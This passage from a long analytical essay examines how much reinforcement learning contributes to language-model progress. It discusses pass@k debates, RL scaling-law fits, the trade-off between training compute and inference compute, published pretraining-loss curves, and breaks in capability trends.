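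Taken literally, this definition makes the question trivial. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every possible text, including every correct solution. (Common sampling methods cut off the least likely tokens, but then what the model can write depends on the cutoff.) Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic. That is reasonable, but it makes "ability" depend on the number of attempts allowed, so two researchers who choose different numbers can draw opposite conclusions from the same model. Allowing many attempts can also require a lot of computation. The base model that Zhang and colleagues studied wrote about 3,250 tokens per AIME answer, so 1,024 attempts at one problem would take about 3.3 million tokens.

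Pass@k also assumes a perfect judge that can pick out one correct solution among a thousand wrong ones. Suppose instead that the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones, like the verifier in the earlier example. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% of the accepted answers are correct. If training raises its success rate to 30%, about 88% are correct. Taking the most common answer doesn't help the untrained model either, since a correct answer that appears once loses to any wrong answer that appears twice.

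The answer changes when nobody can pick out the correct sample. With a complete set of tests or a proof checker, a base model given many attempts may solve much the same problems as a trained model given a few, in which case training mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. Without a good checker, the base model's rare successes are nearly useless to the user. The same is true of tasks that allow only one attempt, such as sending a message or placing an order.

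Rare successes matter to the developer because GRPO can learn from them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, about 1.6% of GRPO groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer, which may be enough for the model to start improving. A high pass@k in a base model therefore suggests that training could make the model reliable on a problem, even if it is of little use there today.

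Yue and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that, when mid-sized models are trained for a few hundred steps on mathematics or programming, much of the gain in accuracy comes from problems the base model could already solve sometimes. It also supports the claim that training often makes a model's answers less varied and may leave it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. It doesn't establish that the base model sets a general ceiling, and the BoxNet results are evidence against such a ceiling at any realistic number of attempts.

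Critics of the view that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities can claim that it puts solutions within practical reach that the base model almost never found, and that it can teach a model to combine skills it already has. But reaching more solutions doesn't by itself show that the trained model uses methods the base model lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the use of reinforcement learning doesn't in itself determine whether a model gains new abilities. On this view, rewards help to create abilities when developers combine them with something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information.

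Neither side has tested the largest training runs with pass@k comparisons. The models in the main comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers' own runs lasted 200 to 450 steps. R1-Zero, by comparison, had 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps.

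## How much does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

A lab that wants to run reinforcement learning for even longer than DeepSeek did with R1-Zero has to pay for the run before it knows the result, so it would like to use smaller runs to forecast the gain. Such forecasts have been possible for pretraining since 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about the same fraction. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to divide a fixed compute budget is to increase parameters and training tokens in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws.

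### A curve with a ceiling

Reinforcement learning needs a different formula, because a pass rate can't rise above 100% and may stop well below it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) looking for one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 math problems, held back another 1,000, and measured every 100 steps how often the model solved those. The pass rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ followed an S-shaped curve:

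$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours, with $B$ equal to 1. It solves 45% of the problems after 2,000 hours, 55% after 10,000, 57.3% after 20,000 and 59.7% after 200,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds 2.4 percentage points.

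To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues ran one training job for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first half, and extrapolated. The fit put the ceiling at 64.5%, and the pass rate leveled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%, and leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered its ceiling to 74%. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, and a lab planning a tenfold increase would have to extrapolate much further. With a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 hours, and that forecast was also accurate.

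DAPO's clipped update rule reached a much lower ceiling than two newer rules, one of which, CISPO, caps a token's weight but keeps learning from it. Rounding error mattered about as much as the choice of update rule. It causes the processors that write the answers and those that compute the updates to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Doing the last layer's arithmetic in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about two points of each other, so the nine-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs.

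The combined recipe, ScaleRL, had a higher ceiling than the published methods of DeepSeek and others. But when the researchers removed one ingredient at a time, the ceiling hardly moved and training mostly became slower. Even going back to DAPO's rule gave a similar ceiling. So some of the low ceilings in the first round of experiments probably came from unstable training, which several different changes can fix, rather than from limits on what the model could learn. Raising the maximum answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling more convincingly. Using a larger model also raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

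Short experiments can therefore lead researchers to pick the wrong method. For example, a small batch of problems per update looked better at first but worse later. Varying the number of attempts per problem between 8 and 32 made no clear difference as long as the total batch stayed the same. *IsoCompute Playbook* covers the number of attempts in more depth.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different formula to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In their version the failure rate, rather than the pass rate, follows a power law:

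$$\log(1-R)=-k\log C+E$$

If $k$ were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining failures. Larger models had a higher $k$, but it grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion model outperformed the 72-billion one because the same compute allowed more training steps. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models closely. It sets no ceiling on performance, however, so it implies that enough training would eventually remove every failure. Khatri and colleagues' experience with power laws makes that hard to believe far beyond the data.

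Tan and colleagues also found that repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no harm, while 100 repetitions led to overfitting. The gains carried over to other mathematics tests but hardly at all to programming or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Both formulas predict performance only on problems like those in training, but developers usually also want to know how a model will do on other kinds of problems.

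### Straight lines and where they stop

Most runs end before the ceiling comes into view. The S-curve then has no reliable value for $A$, and researchers can use a simpler form:

$$R(C)=R_{\text{ref}}+b\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the pass rate at a chosen amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and every tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ points. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derived this line from Khatri's curve as an approximation that holds before training saturates. In the example above, going from about 630 to 6,300 GPU-hours adds 15.6 points. A line fitted to that stretch would predict another 15.6 points for every further tenfold increase, but the model has less than 8 points left to gain. Shen and colleagues saw the line fail in this way when strong models neared the top score on easy tests.

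Even a good fit in one environment may not carry over to another. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from October, studied agents that learn two video games from scratch. It had agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the wins into chess-style ratings. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase. An agent with that lead beats the one trained with less compute about four times in five. Average game scores, which are closer to the pass rates used for language models, gave much worse forecasts.

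In Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, the larger of two agents did better than the smaller one at a compute budget of 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, worse at three times that budget, and better again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the agents first learned to fight enemies for points, then stopped fighting when they found that entering a dungeon earned more points. Swapping one skill for another doesn't require more capacity, and the smaller agent could play more games with the same compute. The researchers therefore argue against expecting a scaling law for every reinforcement learning environment.

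One reversal in one game is weak evidence for such a broad claim, particularly since the overall trend in Craftax stayed predictable. The networks were also small and had no pretraining. The worry still applies to language models, because a reward that is easy to earn in one of a run's many environments could crowd out learning in another. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together, both pass rates followed the expected curve, but this was an easy test because the two subjects are closely related.

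### What pretraining contributes

All of these fits take the starting model as given. To find out how pretraining changes the returns, researchers have to train many models from scratch, which is too expensive with ordinary text. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues did it with chess, where a model with only 20 million parameters can play reasonably well and a computer can check every move.

They followed the same stages as a language model's training. Ten sizes of model, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict the next token of human games from the website Lichess, with four tokens to a move. The models then went through SFT on puzzles with a written-out chain of thought, which gave possible continuations proposed by an earlier model, followed by the best line. In the last stage, GRPO, the reward was 1 if the model found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.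 For each of four sizes, the researchers ran this last stage on models from 8 to 11 different points in pretraining, 36 combinations in all, and tested the results on 1,480 new puzzles.

Pretraining loss on held-out games closely predicted how many puzzles a model solved after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 in absolute value with a small amount of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 with a large amount. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, as did larger models, though the effect of size was weaker. So in the straight-line formula, the loss determines $R_{\text{ref}}$, while the amount of pretraining data and, to a lesser degree, model size determine $b$.

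This gives some support to OpenAI's interest in perplexity as a measure of progress, since the loss may predict how well a model will do once it has learned to use a chain of thought. But the chess models all trained on the same kind of games, so the comparison is only weak evidence about two companies' models trained on different data.

A developer with a fixed compute budget also has to decide how to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at the smallest budgets to 32% at the largest. Reinforcement learning does little for a weak starting model, so compute should go to pretraining first, but further pretraining helps less once the model is good. Shen and colleagues used their fitted formula to extrapolate to other sizes, and estimated an optimal share of about 20% for a model of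 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million. These shares are for the score on a single attempt. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from the bottom of the model's ranking into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that had ranked highly from the start. Shen and colleagues describe the correct moves that rose this way as nearly absent before training. But they counted any move with a probability below 5% as nearly absent, and a move with a 4% chance would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. Some of these gains would therefore count as sharpening under the pass@k definition.

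After training, the models also considered more alternatives at each position in their chains of thought and proposed better ones, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

To test whether the chess results hold in another domain, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions, at 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Versions with lower pretraining loss again performed better after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained for longer improved faster. The experiment covered only one model size and one subject, so the chess percentages shouldn't be read as advice for a frontier lab.

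In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can start to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied GRPO to versions saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K's word problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well on a single attempt as the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The model trained without SFT saw no worked solutions after pretraining, although its pretraining text contained plenty.

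The earliest results are less reliable than they look. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), an earlier blog post on the work, the researchers ran the early versions with four random seeds and reported the best result. Some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens didn't improve on the test, even though their training rewards looked almost identical to those of the successful runs.

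On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning added 5 to 10 points but didn't catch up with SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to improve this result. A model with four times as many parameters started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made the gain much larger, and reinforcement learning then matched SFT. Pretraining on relevant text seems to give a model the early successes that reinforcement learning needs, and to take less compute than making the model larger.

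Early reinforcement learning also did better than SFT on tests outside mathematics. SFT lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it about the same.

### Longer training or longer answers

A lab can also spend compute on letting the finished model think for longer. It pays for training once but for inference every time somebody asks a question. Toby Ord argued in two essays from October 2025 that inference compute had contributed more to progress than training compute.

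In the first essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores at several answer lengths, and they lie on a straight line when the number of tokens is on a logarithmic scale. He then read off the line's value at the older model's answer length. The gap between that value and the older model's score is the gain at equal tokens, and any further gain comes from longer answers.

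| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg divided the gains about equally between training and longer outputs. They measured the training effect with the model's thinking switched off, but in that mode it still wrote about twice as much as the older model, so they counted part of the benefit of length as a training effect.

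Ord's split is a sound account of who pays for the gain, but it is less informative about what caused it. As he notes, reinforcement learning taught the model to use answers up to 30 times as long. If he could have compared the two models at the longer length, the older one would probably have used the extra tokens poorly, and most of the improvement would have counted as a gain from training. His numbers also depend on one company's models and on his guess about the starting point.

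In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared the two charts OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME accuracy against training compute and inference compute. Each covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale without numbers. Over that range, he read accuracy as rising from about 20% to 80% with inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with training compute. He concluded that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold rise in inference compute.

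A hundredfold increase in compute is two tenfold increases, each of which adds 30 points for inference and 16.5 for training. Gaining the same 60 points through training would therefore take about 3.6 tenfold increases.

| Chart reading | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1: 20% to 80% over 100-fold | 30 | 100-fold |
| Training, o1: 33% to 66% over 100-fold | 16.5 | about 4,300-fold |
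| Training, o1 and o3: 26% to 88% over 10,000-fold | 15.5 | about 7,400-fold |

Ord rounds the training slope to half the inference slope, which gives four tenfold steps, or a 10,000-fold increase. Both lines are probably the middle of S-curves that flatten at the ends, so the true figure could be closer to his than the straight lines suggest. But small errors change the estimate a lot. It would be about 1,200-fold if the o1 training curve ran from 30% to 69%, and about 28,000-fold if it ran from 36% to 63%.

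Ord also notes that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning, which fits his rule. o3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, but he infers GPT-5's training compute from the rule, so that case can't confirm it. According to Kourabi and Patel, o3 and the GPT-5 series use the same base model as o1. If so, differences in pretraining don't affect the comparison, although better training tasks and algorithms still might.

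Ord argued that scaling reinforcement learning is cheap only while it is a small part of the training bill. If pretraining costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs 0.01, ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.1. Once the two cost the same, ten times more raises it from 2 units to 11. A chart shown at xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached that point, and Ord expected the others to follow soon. He wrote that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase.

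The research group Epoch AI replied in February with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which accepts much of this. It agrees that longer answers are often the cheaper way to improve on a task the model can already do with enough effort, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before. Its first objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind some of this trend.

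Falling prices make the burden Ord describes less lasting, but they don't change how much training compute it takes to match a gain from more inference. The second objection does affect that ratio. Epoch AI points out that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the axis, and that better algorithms can make the training curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO. If a lab could double the slope of o1's training curve, going from 20% to 80% would take about 66 times more compute instead of thousands of times more. But Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, and nobody outside the labs knows how much the labs' methods have improved. The 10,000-fold figure is best treated as a rough estimate based on one company's early models.

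### Where the labs put their compute

Labs have moved well past the cheap stage that Ord described. In an essay after the release of o3, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small compared with pretraining. The firm later estimated the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Lambert showed that estimate in his November 2026 talk.

| Use of compute | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
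|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |

This is an outside estimate, as neither company publishes such a breakdown, and the figures for the later quarters are projections. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean less pretraining. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, so 7% of the recent total could be at least 67% of the old one.

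The shares also don't show how much compute went into any one model. Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, such as experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A lot of reinforcement learning compute is also used for things other than updating the model. Lambert lists language models that grade the answers, tasks that last for hours and fill up memory, and monitoring of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI put at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. A lab that uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning may therefore get far fewer than ten times as many training steps.

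## How much of recent frontier progress comes from the change of objective?

Outsiders can't tell from a lab's spending on reinforcement learning how much that training contributed to progress. Between one release and the next, a lab may enlarge the model, improve its pretraining data, run more reinforcement learning, teach the model to use tools and let it think for longer. Outsiders see only the combined effect of these changes on test scores.

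In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published pretraining losses for their models, which makes the causes of recent progress a little easier to separate. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining and doesn't affect the base model's loss. If two models have the same loss and very different scores, most of the difference probably comes from something the labs did after pretraining.

### What the labs measured

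OpenAI reported the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own source code. Private code is a good test because it isn't on the internet for a model to memorize. One member of the GPT-4.5 team, whom the notes *GPT 4.5* quote, called the codebase "a very good held out" and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for a company's code.)

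Loss on code has drawbacks as a measure. OpenAI concedes that it is a poor one for GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A lab can also lower its loss on code by pretraining on more code, which may not help the model much elsewhere. Zvi also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for it. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually covers the same code in fewer tokens, so each token is harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, the loss of a model that predicted the code equally well would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's reported loss of about 0.90 would then be a real improvement of around 5%, although it looks like less than 1%.

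Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. Its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft suggested dividing the loss by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, replied to OpenAI on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The two companies measured loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

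Kaplan then compared loss with an index of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic keeps an internal version of it. Epoch AI explains this kind of calculation in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where it builds a mathematics index on a matching scale. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

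where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a_j$ equal to 2, a model half a unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance, and one half a unit below has a 27% chance. Fitting all the answers at once gives each model an ability score, even if some models skipped some tests. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

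A gain of 20 points is therefore the gap between those two models on the tests in the index, not a 20% increase in ability. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7, so gaps of two or three points may be noise.

### The same loss with different scores

The Chinese technology site that published IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the main figures from Kaplan's comparison.

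| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, although their losses differ by only 0.002. The natural explanation is that OpenAI built both on the same or nearly the same base model, as Kourabi and Patel had claimed. OpenAI doesn't disclose which models share a base, so outsiders have to infer it, as AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* does. The nearly equal losses rule out a large difference in how well the two base models predict code, but they don't prove that the models share a base.

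*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22 points. That is probably right, but the comparison can't separate reinforcement learning from OpenAI's other changes after pretraining, which may have included different SFT data, better training algorithms and more tool training. Above all, o3 writes a long chain of thought before it answers and GPT-4o usually doesn't, so the index compares two models that use very different amounts of compute on each question. Ord had attributed most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains to longer answers, and the Claude figures support his assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the same base model as its predecessor.

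The step from o1 to o3 is a cleaner comparison in this respect, since both models reason at length. o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1, while o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. Ord estimates that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. So the first large amount of reinforcement learning, together with the long answers it made useful, raised the score more than twice as much as the next tenfold increase. This comparison covers only three models, and a couple of points on this scale could be noise.

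OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5, by contrast, at a much larger scale but didn't train it to reason at length. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, so it gives the true next token about 3% more probability on average. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, that difference makes the whole passage over a trillion times more probable. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o and twelve lower than o3.

Putting three of these models in a grid shows which comparison is missing.

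| | Without long-reasoning training | With long-reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of about 0.88 | GPT-4.5: 137 | no published score |

If the two improvements simply added up, a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 would score 159. But in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better-pretrained models also gained more from reinforcement learning, so the score might be higher. Suppose it were 165, an invented number that is 38 points above GPT-4o. A lab that improved pretraining first would credit 10 of those points to pretraining and 28 to reinforcement learning. A lab that did the reinforcement learning first would credit 22 to it and 16 to pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share would be 74% or 58% depending only on the order, so there may be no single answer to how much it contributed, even with perfect data.

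A large pretrained model can also improve a smaller one without changing the smaller one's loss. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, reports a SemiAnalysis claim that Anthropic finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, didn't release it, and used it to write training data and supply rewards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing much the same with Orion, later released as GPT-4.5. If this is true, part of the gain that looks like post-training in the table came from pretraining a different model. Price may have been a motive. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a small model with most of a large one's ability was the better product.

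### Pretraining picks up again

At the end of 2024 it was reasonable to suspect that gains from pretraining were slowing. Bloomberg and The Information had reported disappointing large training runs at all three leading labs, and The Information wrote that the improvement from GPT-4 to Orion was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI's loss data partly supports this suspicion. Zvi points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. This suggests that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

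*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to the 0.76 that OpenAI reports for a later model would take six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one. That drop is about five times the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

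Reinforcement learning after pretraining can't have caused this fall, because the loss is the base model's. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the work, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the curve as confirmation that pretraining kept improving while public attention was on RLVR. He says pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. He also asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the improvement came from better methods or more compute.

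Toby Ord worries that the curve's steep shape is an artifact of the measurement. Zvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out text. The line after February 2026 is also based on just a few models. But an artifact would have to be large to erase a sevenfold change in slope.

Pachocki reports that when OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving, one after another, the open mathematics problems that the company had been posing to its models for over a year. He concludes that new abilities come mainly from lowering the loss, and he expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, though he can't say which. Zvi objects that this may be only a correlation, since everything about the models improves over time. A test that gave the lower-loss model the same post-training and thinking time as its predecessor would settle the question,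 but OpenAI didn't publish one. The nearest substitute so far is the chess work by Shen and colleagues, in which pretraining loss closely predicted the results after reinforcement learning.

Some evidence comes from tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without visible steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. According to IT之家, Kaplan agrees that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally. This evidence avoids the main weakness of the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, because a model that writes no steps can't have improved by writing more of them. It also suggests that pretraining increases how much reasoning a model can do internally, while reinforcement learning teaches it to reason in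 writing.

### Better data or better models

Pretraining can improve while its objective stays the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out how. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of text. They then trained combinations of these at several sizes, pairing old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training text differed, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

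In the six years to 2025, better training data cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better architectures, optimizers and settings cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and a formula that added their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

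The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens of training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public collections drew on internet-wide scrapes, and some used a trained classifier to select the pages that would improve a model most.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and the leading labs work at a scale millions of times larger. There are good reasons to expect a different split at that scale. The quality of the training text matters more for a small model, because it has less capacity and can't absorb mediocre text along with the good as a large model can. Many model improvements also do nothing for efficiency on a small run, so they look nearly worthless in these experiments. Their purpose is to stop a large run from breaking down, for instance when the numbers inside the network grow out of control or the processors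 run out of memory. Patel and Han acknowledge this, and they didn't examine text written by other models, which the labs now use heavily.

Pretraining decisions now depend partly on the objective used later in training. Patel and Han note that the leading models train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. The rule minimizes the compute used in pretraining, but a lab that plans to generate enormous numbers of attempts in reinforcement learning, and then serve the model to customers, prefers a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

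### Two breaks in the trend

Comparing individual models leaves out most releases. Trends across many models use more of the data but can only show correlation.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. In another calculation, Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% and dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. A curve fitted to a few record-setting models can't date the change to the exact month, but the early date is some reason to doubt that reasoning models explain the whole speedup.

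In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more careful test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checking how well they predicted the following six months. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the index, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, and the mathematics index. Two straight lines fit all three best, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well. Epoch AI also warns that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months, so "reasoning model" refers to the combination.

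WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, was the exception. A single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at anything like it. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. This pattern is what one would expect if RLVR caused the acceleration. It also means that the index probably overstates how much the new objective improved models in general. (WeirdML's record from before reasoning models is only about a year long, so it could have missed a modest change.)

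The trend differs by company. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI, which set nearly all the records for a while. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024. Their break came in late 2025 and was about the same size. The slope doubled, and the trend was roughly straight before and after.

Nostalgebraist doubts the common view that Anthropic's progress sped up because AI was doing a growing share of the research. Nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's doubling in 2024, when coding agents weren't good enough to help much. And if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reinforcement learning, the frontier should now be advancing four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its speed once, at different times. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic began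 large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

METR reached the other conclusion in November 2026, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI-assisted research. METR had information that nostalgebraist didn't, including scores for unreleased models. Zvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as one jump with no lasting change of pace, whereas nostalgebraist thinks the break is visible in the public index too. Either reading is possible because there are so few models.

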